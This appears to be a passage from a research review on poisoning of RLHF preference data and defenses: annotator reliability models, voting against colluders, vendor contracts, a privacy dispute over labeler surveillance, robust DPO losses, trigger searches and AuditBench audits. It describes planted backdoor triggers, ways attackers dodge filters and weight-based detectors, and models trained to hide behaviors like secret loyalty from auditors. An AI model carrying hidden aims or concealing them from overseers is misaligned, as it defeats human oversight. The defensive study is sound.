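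Honest people may be less consistent than that example assumes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two public datasets in which people rated prompts or answers on a 100-point scale. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of cases in one dataset and 36 percent in the other. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These results do not give a value for δ, because people were rating items rather than choosing between two answers. They do suggest that a developer who punished every contradiction would lose many honest annotators.

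### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the right labels and each annotator's accuracy together, without test questions. It starts from provisional labels, such as majority votes, and measures how often each annotator matches them. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to accurate annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

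Suppose the method has reached these estimates for three annotators, who now disagree about a new pair:

| Annotator | Estimated accuracy | Vote | Chance of this vote if A is better | Chance of this vote if B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 60% | B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Third | 60% | B | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Multiplying the chances gives 0.144 if A is better and 0.036 if B is better. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the vote, the probability that A is better is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80 percent, even though B won the vote two to one. The method can also use votes from an annotator who usually lies. If the third annotator were right only 20 percent of the time, that annotator's vote for B would count as evidence for A.

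*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom were adversarial, meaning that they were wrong more often than random guessing would be. With five labels on each product, majority voting recovered 87.3 percent of the true categories and Dawid-Skene recovered 94.4 percent. When mediocre annotators replaced the two adversaries, Dawid-Skene's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. These results may not carry over to poisoned preference labels, because products have true categories and attackers who are usually wrong are the easiest kind to find.

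In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 preference comparisons from 227 annotators, with a third option for ties. The annotators' average reliability was 0.646, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Some scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labeled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. A developer who dismissed everyone with a low score would therefore mostly have removed occasional contributors.

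The researchers then trained models on the inferred labels, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. With DPO on MultiPref, Llama-3 8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent, but Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent. Under the researchers' preferred setting, an evenly split comparison still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one. The experiments included no deliberate attackers, so the results apply only to ordinary disagreement among annotators.

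An attacker could avoid a low score by corrupting few labels. If an annotator with an honest accuracy of 80 percent flipped one label in ten, producing 212 corrupt labels in 2,120 comparisons, their measured accuracy would fall only to 74 percent, well within the normal range.

Colluders are a greater problem, because Dawid-Skene assumes that people make their errors independently. If three of the five people who label a subject always vote together, their votes will match the estimated labels nearly all the time. The method will then rate the two honest annotators as unreliable and give the colluders even more weight than a simple vote would.

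### Several votes on each comparison

A developer can limit collusion by sending each comparison to three randomly chosen annotators and training only on the majority label. If 5 percent of annotators are colluding, they hold at least two of the three votes with probability:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

If colluders control 5 percent of annotator accounts and three randomly assigned annotators vote on each comparison, the colluders will hold a majority on about 290 comparisons in a dataset of 40,000. They would decide 2,000 if one person labeled each comparison. If one person controls 10 percent of the accounts, that person will hold a majority on 2.8 percent of comparisons. The developer has to combine the votes before training, because if all three labels go into the dataset separately, the colluders still supply 5 percent of the labels.

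A single colluder can still decide the result when the two honest annotators disagree. Exactly one of the three voters is a colluder in 13.5 percent of comparisons. If honest people agree 73 percent of the time, the other two split in 27 percent of those cases. That adds 3.7 percent, so the colluders control about 4.4 percent of all comparisons, only slightly less than the 5 percent they would control without voting. Three votes therefore protect clear-cut judgments, such as the difference between a refusal and a dangerous answer, far better than close calls about style or opinion.

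The arithmetic also assumes that annotators are assigned to comparisons independently. If one vendor recruits all three annotators and decides who sees which comparison, a corrupt vendor can send every comparison it wants to corrupt to people it controls. It then holds a majority on 100 percent of those comparisons, and the developer receives unanimous labels that look unusually reliable. This can also happen on a smaller scale when annotators choose their own tasks, because several colluders can pick the same one.

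### Colluding accounts and identity checks

Colluding accounts may agree with one another more often than honest accounts do, but random assignment makes this hard to detect. If 400 accounts label 40,000 comparisons, and each comparison gets three votes from different accounts, each account labels about 300 comparisons and shares only one or two with any other account, on average.

A developer could solve this by giving all 400 accounts the same 50 comparisons, which adds 20,000 labels to the original 120,000. The comparisons should be matters of taste, because honest people all give the same answer to an easy question. If two honest accounts agree 73 percent of the time, about two of the nearly 80,000 pairs of accounts would match on at least 48 of the 50 comparisons by chance. If one person ran 40 accounts that agreed with each other 95 percent of the time, more than 400 pairs would match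 that closely. Real annotators who share a language or background will agree more often than others, so the developer should investigate a match rather than ban the accounts automatically.

Careful colluders would vote honestly on everything except their target. If the target appears in 5 percent of their shared work, their agreement rises only from 73 to about 74 percent. To find them, the developer would have to search each subject separately, with fewer shared comparisons each time.

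Payment details, devices and login times can also link accounts. A residential proxy hides a shared internet connection, but someone who owns 40 accounts still has to collect the money. Identity checks make multiple accounts more expensive to run, because each one needs a document and a matching face. The checks are less effective against rented accounts, since the real owner can pass the check and hand the account back to the renter, and they can't detect bribes. Repeating them during the work makes renting less convenient but intrudes more on honest people.

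### Records, and who ranks the answers

A useful record links every label to an account, a time and the exact text the annotator saw. With these records, a developer can search for unusual words that only one account uses. This search would expose a trigger such as SUDO but not one as common as "How".

Records also let a developer undo some of the damage from a corrupt account by deleting its labels and retraining the reward model. Without account numbers, the developer might have to discard the whole batch. Public datasets often lack them. Huang and colleagues found no annotator identifiers in HelpSteer2, a widely used collection, and had to treat each position in its lists of labels as if it belonged to one person. The account numbers can be random, so the training team does not need to know anyone's name.

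The most effective protection against a secret trigger is to have different people write the prompts and rank the answers. Suppose attackers write 2,126 prompts containing the trigger, the number that worked against a policy in the first jailbreak-trigger experiment, and make up 5 percent of the people who rank answers. With one randomly chosen ranker per prompt, only about 106 of those prompts go to an attacker. With three rankers per prompt, attackers have a majority on about 15.

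Separating the tasks costs more because the second person must read the whole conversation before judging its last two replies. Lambert doubts that separation is practical for long conversations. For these, a developer could let the writer choose how the conversation continues but train only on a second person's ranking. This would not stop an attacker who wants to shift the model's behavior on ordinary prompts, because that attacker only needs to judge answers.

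### Controls on labeling vendors

If a developer splits comparisons evenly among three vendors, a corrupt vendor controls every label in its third. Splitting them by subject is worse, because a corrupt vendor assigned to medicine, for example, would supply every label on medical questions. If all three vendors instead vote on every comparison, a corrupt vendor can't outvote the other two when they agree, but it still decides the 27 percent of comparisons on which they disagree.

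The vendors must also be independent in practice. Two vendors may hire the same freelancers or use the same recruiting firm, and one person can hold accounts with both. The developer should therefore decide which annotators receive which comparisons, or at least choose at random from each vendor's list of eligible accounts.

Relabeling a sample in-house can catch a vendor whose annotators all agree with one another, because the new labels come from outside the vendor. Small amounts of corruption are still hard to detect. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time. If a vendor flipped a random 5 percent of labels, that rate would fall to 61.7 percent. In a sample of 1,000 comparisons, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points, more than the 1.3-point drop. The developer would need to relabel roughly 5,500 comparisons for the drop to equal two standard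 deviations. At five minutes each, that would take about 460 hours and cost $46,000 at $100 an hour.

A random sample is even less likely to expose a trigger. A sample of 1,000 from the 42,537 harmlessness comparisons would contain, on average, about five of the 212 that included SUDO, among hundreds of ordinary disagreements. A more efficient review would check labels that contradict a trusted reward model on clear-cut pairs, or several labels from each account on each sensitive subject.

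Contract terms can give the developer the evidence needed to look for poisoning. The most useful term would require the vendor to deliver each annotator's original choice, under a random account number, along with any later change and the name of the reviewer who made it. Other terms could forbid unapproved subcontracting, require prompt notice of a breach, and let an outside auditor inspect the labeling software without warning. A corrupt vendor could falsify its own logs, so sending each click directly to the developer's server is better than relying on the vendor to keep records.

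Public guidance contains little about dishonest preference labels. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that distinguishes attackers who control training labels from those who do not. The same year, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies advised organizations to track where their AI data came from and to authenticate changes with digital signatures. The EU's AI Act includes annotation and labeling in its data-governance rules for high-risk systems, and requires providers of these systems to take measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

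Signatures and origin records would help against an intruder who alters a finished file, but they cannot show whether the annotator answered honestly, because a dishonest choice can also have a valid signature.

### The cost in money and minority views

At $1 to $10 per label, 40,000 comparisons cost between $40,000 and $400,000. Getting three votes on each comparison raises the cost to between $120,000 and $1.2 million. A developer could save money by buying extra votes only for sensitive subjects, rare words and prompts from new accounts.

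Voting also hides sincere disagreement. In the earlier 80-to-20 example, the majority of three randomly chosen people favors A 89.6 percent of the time. A reward model trained on those majority labels learns a score gap of 2.15 instead of 1.39, although no one's opinion has changed. With five voters, A wins 94.2 percent of the time and the gap grows to 2.79. A developer who also dismisses annotators for disagreeing with the majority would exaggerate the preference further.

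Reliability models have a similar effect, because they assume that each comparison has one true preference. Huang and colleagues left ties out of training, and applying their model to MultiPref raised the share of comparisons classified as ties from 12 to 29 percent. Some of those ties may have come from careless labeling, but others may have reflected reasonable disagreement.

Removing inconsistent annotators can also shift the labels in one direction. In one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the less consistent annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points out of 100 less harmful. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness on 18.6 percent of prompts. Age, politics and other traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the developer could not have used them to screen annotators in advance. The researchers leave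 open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's 2022 project let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and banned only a few whose work was very poor. DeepMind instead asked annotators whether an answer broke specific rules, such as a ban on threatening statements. Answers to narrow questions like these are easier to check, and an attacker has less room to pass off a corrupt label as a matter of taste. However, honest annotators also find it harder to object to something the rules don't mention.

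### Surveillance and the complaints against Scale AI

On October 27, 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. In its announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb accuses Scale of violating EU data protection law by collecting huge amounts of personal data and forcing workers through invasive biometric checks before they can earn money.

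*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports noyb's claim that tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people worked. *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the filings mention as many as 19 trackers, and that the French complaint alleges a service called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. noyb also says that four workers requested copies of their personal data and received no answer, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

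Scale rejected the complaints the next day as "unfounded and inaccurate". According to EconoTimes, Scale told Reuters that it discloses its data practices and requires workers' consent. It said it uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. A spokesperson added that on some projects, workers themselves activate a separate tool that records their time and screen activity. Scale also said that it does not sell workers' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

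Popular AI points out that the consent argument is complicated by Outlier's August 2026 notice on screen monitoring. Under EU data protection law, Outlier bases the monitoring on its "legitimate interests", a separate legal ground from consent, and expressly not on consent. Workers can refuse monitoring, but then they cannot do paid work on projects that require it. The tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and may capture personal messages or other browser tabs. Scale normally deletes the screenshots after seven days. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot.

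These forms of monitoring differ in how much they could help against poisoning. Face checks can expose rented accounts, and screenshots can show someone copying answers from a chatbot, but neither can show why a person preferred one answer. Advertising trackers don't verify labels, and they could weaken security if they send details of confidential work to other companies. Hidden test questions, voting and searches for linked accounts mostly need only a record of which account chose which answer, so a vendor could run them without taking screenshots.

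noyb has asked the regulators to investigate and consider fines. They have not yet ruled on the allegations, and Rijo questions whether they will fine a company that has no base in the EU.

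## Training methods and model tests meant to limit the damage

Some corrupt labels will get past any check on annotators and vendors. A developer can try to filter them out, choose a training method that limits their influence, or test the finished model for signs of tampering. Researchers have tested most of these defenses only against attacks that weren't designed to evade them, so a defense that worked in those tests may fail against an attacker who knows about it.

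### Filtering out suspicious comparisons

Wu and colleagues tested three existing defenses against their attack on LLaMA-7B. The attack promotes or demotes one answer by flipping 0.3 percent of the labels.

| Defense | How it works | Effect on the language model attack | Effect in other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral outlier removal | Represents each pair as numbers and removes the pairs that lie farthest from the rest | Almost none | Little |
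| Loss outlier removal | Trains a reward model, removes the comparisons it fits worst, and trains again | Almost none | Some, mainly in Atari games |
| ALIBI | Adds random noise to the labels to limit the influence of any one of them, then estimates the original labels | Almost none | With 10% of product comparisons flipped, cut the attack's success from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion |

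The attack on the language model stayed close to 100 percent effective. The researchers left out a fourth defense, Meta-Sift, because it would have required too much computation at that scale. They do not explain why the defenses failed.

The repeated answers that made the attack strong probably explain much of the failure. Suppose the target answer appears in ten comparisons and the attacker flips the labels on eight of them. The reward model learns to score the answer highly, so it fits the eight flipped labels well and the two honest ones badly. A filter that removes badly fitted comparisons would remove the honest labels and keep the flipped ones.

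Flipped labels are also hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. The loss filter removed 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker had flipped, or about 135 out of 30,000. If the reward model's predictions differed from a quarter of the labels for innocent reasons, 7,500 comparisons would be candidates for those 135 removals. The researchers also set the filter using the number of labels the attacker had flipped, which no real developer would know.

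The attack was not tailored to any of these defenses, yet they failed. This result is more informative than a success would have been, because an attacker who knew about the defenses should do at least as well.

### Separate data for the reward model and the policy

Baumgärtner and colleagues ran no detector against their attack, which adds comparisons praising or criticizing a named group or company. They say that detection doesn't work against it, but the similarity and accuracy figures behind their claim don't show that a detector would fail.

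A word count might have exposed the poisoned comparisons. In the attack on Anthropic's data, all 2,000 added comparisons contained the same name, such as Planned Parenthood, and the dataset had only about 44,000 honest comparisons. A developer who checked how often each name appeared against an older dataset would probably notice the increase. The count would be less useful for a name that people already mention often.

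The researchers suggest training the reward model and the policy on data from different sources. They base this on the test described earlier, in which a clean reward model rarely picked the attacker's answers unless they were in the majority. They did not train the policy on the clean model's choices, so they only simulated the defense.

They also estimated what an attacker could achieve with access to only one of the datasets. Someone who poisons only the reward model's data would probably need a clean policy whose mention rate is already above the 5.3 percent given earlier. Someone who poisons only the SFT data would need a reward model that prefers the attacker's answers in at least 82.8 percent of pairs. Both thresholds come from experiments in which the attacker had poisoned both datasets. One attack, criticism of Coca Cola, succeeded with a reward model that preferred the attacker's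 answers in only 71.4 percent of pairs.

Sanderson and colleagues found that PPO attacks needed poison in both datasets, which also suggests that keeping the datasets separate would help. Separation would do little to protect DPO, where poisoned comparisons alone could plant a trigger. The defense also depends on the clean reward model giving the attacker's text low scores, and it mostly did not do so on the Reddit data.

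Neither the simulation nor the experiments it was based on included an attacker who tried to get around the separation. An attacker could do so most directly by corrupting both suppliers, or one subcontractor that works for both.

### Reading a reward model's internal features

A reward model outputs a single number without an explanation. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for the reasons behind that number in the model's internal calculations and use them to judge the training data.

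They first trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, starting from Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. For each reward model, they then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the reward model's internal numbers into 16,384 features, only 64 of which can be active at a time. Because so few are active, a person can often tell what a feature responds to, such as a refusal or a discriminatory remark.

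The researchers looked for features that were much more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and 32 features received the highest rating. Each comparison then gets a score:

score = safety of the chosen answer − safety of the rejected answer

An answer's safety is the total activity of its safe features minus that of its unsafe ones, divided by the answer's length. A comparison's score is high when its label clearly favors the safer answer. A low score suggests a wrong label, so the researchers removed the lowest-scoring comparisons and trained new reward models. The table shows accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

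| Reward model | All data | 4% removed at random | 4% removed using reward scores | 4% removed by SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 92.3% | 93.0% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| 3 billion parameters | 94.9% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 96.5% |

The improvement is small, and some of it may be chance, because the smaller model's accuracy varied from 91.2 to 93.0 percent when different amounts of data were removed at random.

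The same scores can help an attacker. When the researchers flipped the labels on the highest-scoring 0.5 percent of comparisons, about 510, safety accuracy fell to 83.1 percent for the smaller model and 86.9 percent for the larger one. Accuracy on ordinary chat questions hardly changed, so a general test would not have revealed the attack. Flipping the same number of labels at random did no damage.

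Shi and colleagues did not run the filter on poisoned data, which would have been the most useful test. It might work on such data, because reversing a label reverses the sign of its score. The comparisons that do the most damage when flipped should therefore drop to the bottom of the list, where the filter would remove them. But this assumes that the features still mean the same thing when the reward model has learned from corrupt labels. A filter based on safety features would also not detect labels that favor a brand or a longer answer.

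### Losses built for random errors

Several variants of DPO are meant to tolerate wrong labels. One of them, rDPO, assumes that each label has the same chance ε of being reversed, whatever the comparison is about. It replaces the usual loss with:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(recorded label) − ε × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the subtraction exactly cancels the effect of random reversals. If 100 people split 80 to 20 in favor of A and chance reverses 30 percent of their labels, the expected count is 62 to 38. With ε set to 0.3, the corrected loss treats this as (0.7 × 62 − 0.3 × 38) / 0.4 = 80 votes for A and 20 for B, the original split.

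An attacker chooses which labels to reverse rather than reversing them at random. Suppose the attacker reverses 40 of the votes for A on this pair and fewer labels on other pairs, keeping the overall rate at 30 percent. The count is now 40 to 60, a false majority for B. The correction is meant to restore the honest majority, but it changes the count to 25 to 75 and increases the score gap in B's favor from 0.41 to 1.10.

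The experiments in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* show the same reversal. The researchers used 160,000 comparisons based on Reddit votes and flipped 30 percent of the labels, either at random or in a targeted attack meant to push the policy in the opposite direction from honest training. The policy was a log-linear model with 384 features. The table uses KL divergence to show how far each method's policy ended up from one that ordinary DPO learned from clean labels. KL divergence is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability.

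| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.289 |
| rDPO, which corrects for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO, which gives less weight to labels the model fits badly | About 0 | 0.082 | 1.066 |
| KLDPO, which gives more weight to labels the model fits badly | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.107 |
| WDPO, which penalizes movement away from the starting policy | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.103 |
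| DPO with a simpler penalty of the same kind | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.130 |

rDPO did best against random flips and worst against targeted ones. DR-DPO probably failed for the same reason as the loss filter. Once the policy has begun to fit the attacker's labels, the honest labels are the ones it fits badly, and the method gives them less weight.

KLDPO and WDPO held up best against the targeted attack, although their designers built them to handle users whose preferences differ from the annotators', not attacks. But even with no attack, both ended up about twice as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO did with 30 percent of its labels flipped at random.

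The targeted attack was built against ordinary DPO. The table therefore shows how each method copes with an attacker who doesn't know about it.

### Removing the comparisons that could do the most harm

The same paper proposes Trim-K, which removes the K comparisons that could affect training the most if their labels were flipped, without identifying which labels actually were.

Each comparison's score is the size of the gradient shift that a flipped label causes in a log-linear policy, with Δ again standing for the difference between the two answers' features:

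score = β × ‖Δ‖

Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses Δ but doesn't change its length, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't alter the scores. The developer calculates the scores once, removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the rest. A variant, Soft-Trim-K, keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight.

The researchers prove a limit on how far the training gradient can end up from the one that clean, untrimmed data would give:

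error ≤ (S + K × δ) / N + K × δ / (N − K)

N is the number of comparisons, S is the sum of the K highest scores, and δ is the highest score among the remaining comparisons. The first part is the bias from discarding data, which would exist even without an attack. The second part is the most that K flips among the remaining comparisons could add.

For example, suppose there are 40,000 comparisons, K is 1,000, the 1,000 highest scores average 1.5β, and the next highest is 1.2β. The trimming bias is then at most 0.068β and the surviving attack at most 0.031β, for a total of at most 0.098β. Without a defense, the worst 1,000 flips could shift the average gradient by S / N, or 0.038β.

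The guarantee is always weaker than the corresponding one for ordinary DPO, because the formula contains S / N and adds to it. Trim-K can still help in practice, since the real bias from trimming may be far below its limit, but a developer without clean labels cannot measure that bias. The paper says its bounds do not rank the methods.

In the experiments on Reddit data, Trim-K removed every corrupt label when an attacker flipped exactly the 48,000 highest-scoring comparisons. The distance from the clean policy fell from 0.155 to 0.018. Trimming clean data by the same amount also gave 0.018, so the remaining error came from discarding comparisons.

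Trim-K did slightly worse than ordinary DPO against the targeted attack, with a distance of 0.335 compared with 0.289. It removed 48,000 comparisons, but these included only 42 percent of the flipped ones. About 27,800 of the comparisons it removed were honest, and the same number of flipped comparisons remained, so the poison rate fell only from 30 to 25 percent.

Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting policy reduced the distance to 0.118. The penalty accounted for most of the reduction, since it gave a distance of 0.130 without any trimming. The same pattern appeared in smaller tests of the targeted attack on three datasets, each with 6,000 training comparisons. These figures use a different set of answers, so they are not comparable with the ones above.

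| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic's data | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

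At a poison rate of 5 percent, the penalty did more harm than the attack on all three datasets. It clearly helped only at poison rates of 20 percent or more. Most of the attacks on language models described earlier needed 5 percent or less, so the method works best at rates that few attackers would need or manage to reach.

The developer also has to choose K without knowing how many labels are corrupt. The guarantee fails if K is too low, and a high K discards useful data. The number of annotators can roughly guide the choice. Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 people labeled the roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, so four of them could corrupt nearly 6 percent. A developer worried about four corrupt annotators would have to discard about that much. In a test with 20 percent of labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty beat ordinary DPO at every K from zero to 32 percent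 of the data, including at zero, where only the penalty was used.

In principle, the guarantee covers an attacker who knows about Trim-K, because it holds for any K flips, but neither attack in the experiments was designed to avoid trimming. An informed attacker could stay just below the cutoff, where flips do almost as much damage and are never trimmed. The proof also applies only to log-linear policies. In a neural network, scores calculated at the start may soon be out of date.

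### Searching a finished model for a trigger

A developer who suspects poisoning can also look for a trigger in the trained model. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find triggers in five LLaMA-2 7B models. The organizers had trained the models with RLHF on Anthropic's harmlessness data and planted a different trigger in each. Contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to any request, made the answers as harmful as possible according to a clean reward model.

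Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The final score was the sum of the five models' average rewards, so lower scores meant more harmful answers. The real triggers lowered the total from 12.0 to −37.7. The winning team reached −33.4, the runner-up −29.7, and the third-place team −20.4. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark.

The teams could not try every string, because the models' vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens. The two best teams narrowed the search by comparing the models. A language model stores each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which changes during training. Tokens in a trigger appear unusually often in one model's training data, so their embeddings should differ most from those in the other four models. For four of the models, this left the winners with 33 to 62 candidate tokens. They then swapped tokens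 at random and kept each change that made the answers more harmful.

A real developer would seldom have four related models with different triggers. It could compare the finished model with an earlier version of itself, but training on unpoisoned data changes embeddings too, and some training methods don't change them at all. The organizers used a poison rate of 25 percent, five times what Rando and Tramèr's original attack needed, and did not test lower rates. Contestants knew that every model had a trigger, and the organizers had not tried to hide the triggers from this kind of search.

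The contest also showed that strings other than the attacker's planted trigger can work. For one model, the winners found a string that produced more harmful answers than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that models with an implanted trigger also gave harmful answers to other trigger words. This makes a working string easier to find, but blocking that string may not disable the attack. Finding one also doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data, because a determined search can find strings that jailbreak unpoisoned models.

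*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that uses two signs of poisoning. Poisoned models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so the scanner can extract some of that text. A trigger also produces distinctive patterns in a model's outputs and in its attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another. AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and reconstructed working triggers for most of the models trained to write vulnerable code. The scanner is designed for fixed triggers, and its creators acknowledge that attackers might switch to triggers that depend on context.

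Other evidence suggests that this limit matters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short texts from a model with a hidden behavior triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one text was related to that behavior. This experiment tested the idea of finding poison by sampling, not the complete scanner. Memorization may also be a weaker clue after PPO, because PPO trains the policy on its own answers instead of the attacker's.

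*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports the clearest test against an informed attacker. Its method examines a model's weights without running the model and ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of a trigger. On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, it ranked a real trigger token first for all 14 ordinary triggers. When the attacker knew what the method examined and arranged training to mislead it, the method failed in all 16 cases. Evading detection did not weaken the trigger, which still worked every time in the eight models where the researchers checked this.

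Researchers have not tested two other methods on the problem a developer would have, which is finding an unknown trigger in a model that generates text. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reconstructs triggers by searching for text that changes a model's output, but its tests used small models trained to classify text, which have few possible outputs to examine. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to separate prompts with a trigger from prompts without one almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger, and it only made the model switch to French or German. This work is more relevant to repair, because turning off some of the features the researchers found suppressed the triggered behavior.

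Once a developer has found a trigger, they could also try to remove it with further preference training on clean comparisons. This seemed to remove triggers that Sanderson and colleagues had planted during SFT, but they did not show that it removes triggers planted through poisoned comparisons.

### Auditing a model for hidden aims

A model that quietly favors a company or a country may have no trigger. An auditor then has to work out what is wrong from the model's behavior, without knowing what to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to measure how well such audits can work. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, self-promotion, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country.

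The researchers implanted the behaviors by fine-tuning, not by corrupting comparisons. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrate the behavior and half on invented documents that describe it. Many of the models then revealed the behavior when asked, so the researchers collected prompts that had produced these disclosures and trained the models to give unrevealing answers instead. This prepared the models for the audit, but only for direct questioning.

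The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model working as an agent. It could question the target model and, in most tests, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any matched the hidden behavior.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
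| A second model writes varied prompts for the target to continue as the user | 53.2% |
| A second model supplies varied first words for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

In one technique, which comes from a 2025 exercise where auditors searched an Anthropic model for a hidden objective, the tested model writes the user's next message. Without a second model to vary the prompts, the three best techniques did no better than ordinary questioning. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped with some tested models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. Some tools produced useful evidence that the auditing agent ignored or misread.

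Success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behavior. For models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. For models trained on demonstrations, the tools helped only modestly, and most of that benefit disappeared when the models had also been trained against confession with the more effective of the two methods. Poisoned comparisons resemble demonstrations more than documents, because they show the model which answers to give without describing the aim behind them. An attack on preference labels might therefore be among the harder cases for these tools, although nobody has tested this with these models.

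The auditor's success also depended on the type of behavior. Flattery and self-promotion appeared in ordinary answers, so the auditor found them reliably just by talking to the model. A model that praises one brand everywhere should be about as easy to catch. Behavior that appears only in certain contexts is harder to find. A secret trigger is an extreme example, because an auditor would have to type the right word by chance.

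These success rates probably understate what a developer could achieve now, because much stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5 are available to run audits. But they don't account for false alarms. The auditor always submitted ten guesses, and would have done so even for a model with no hidden behavior. A developer using it on a real model would have to investigate each guess without knowing whether any of them was right.
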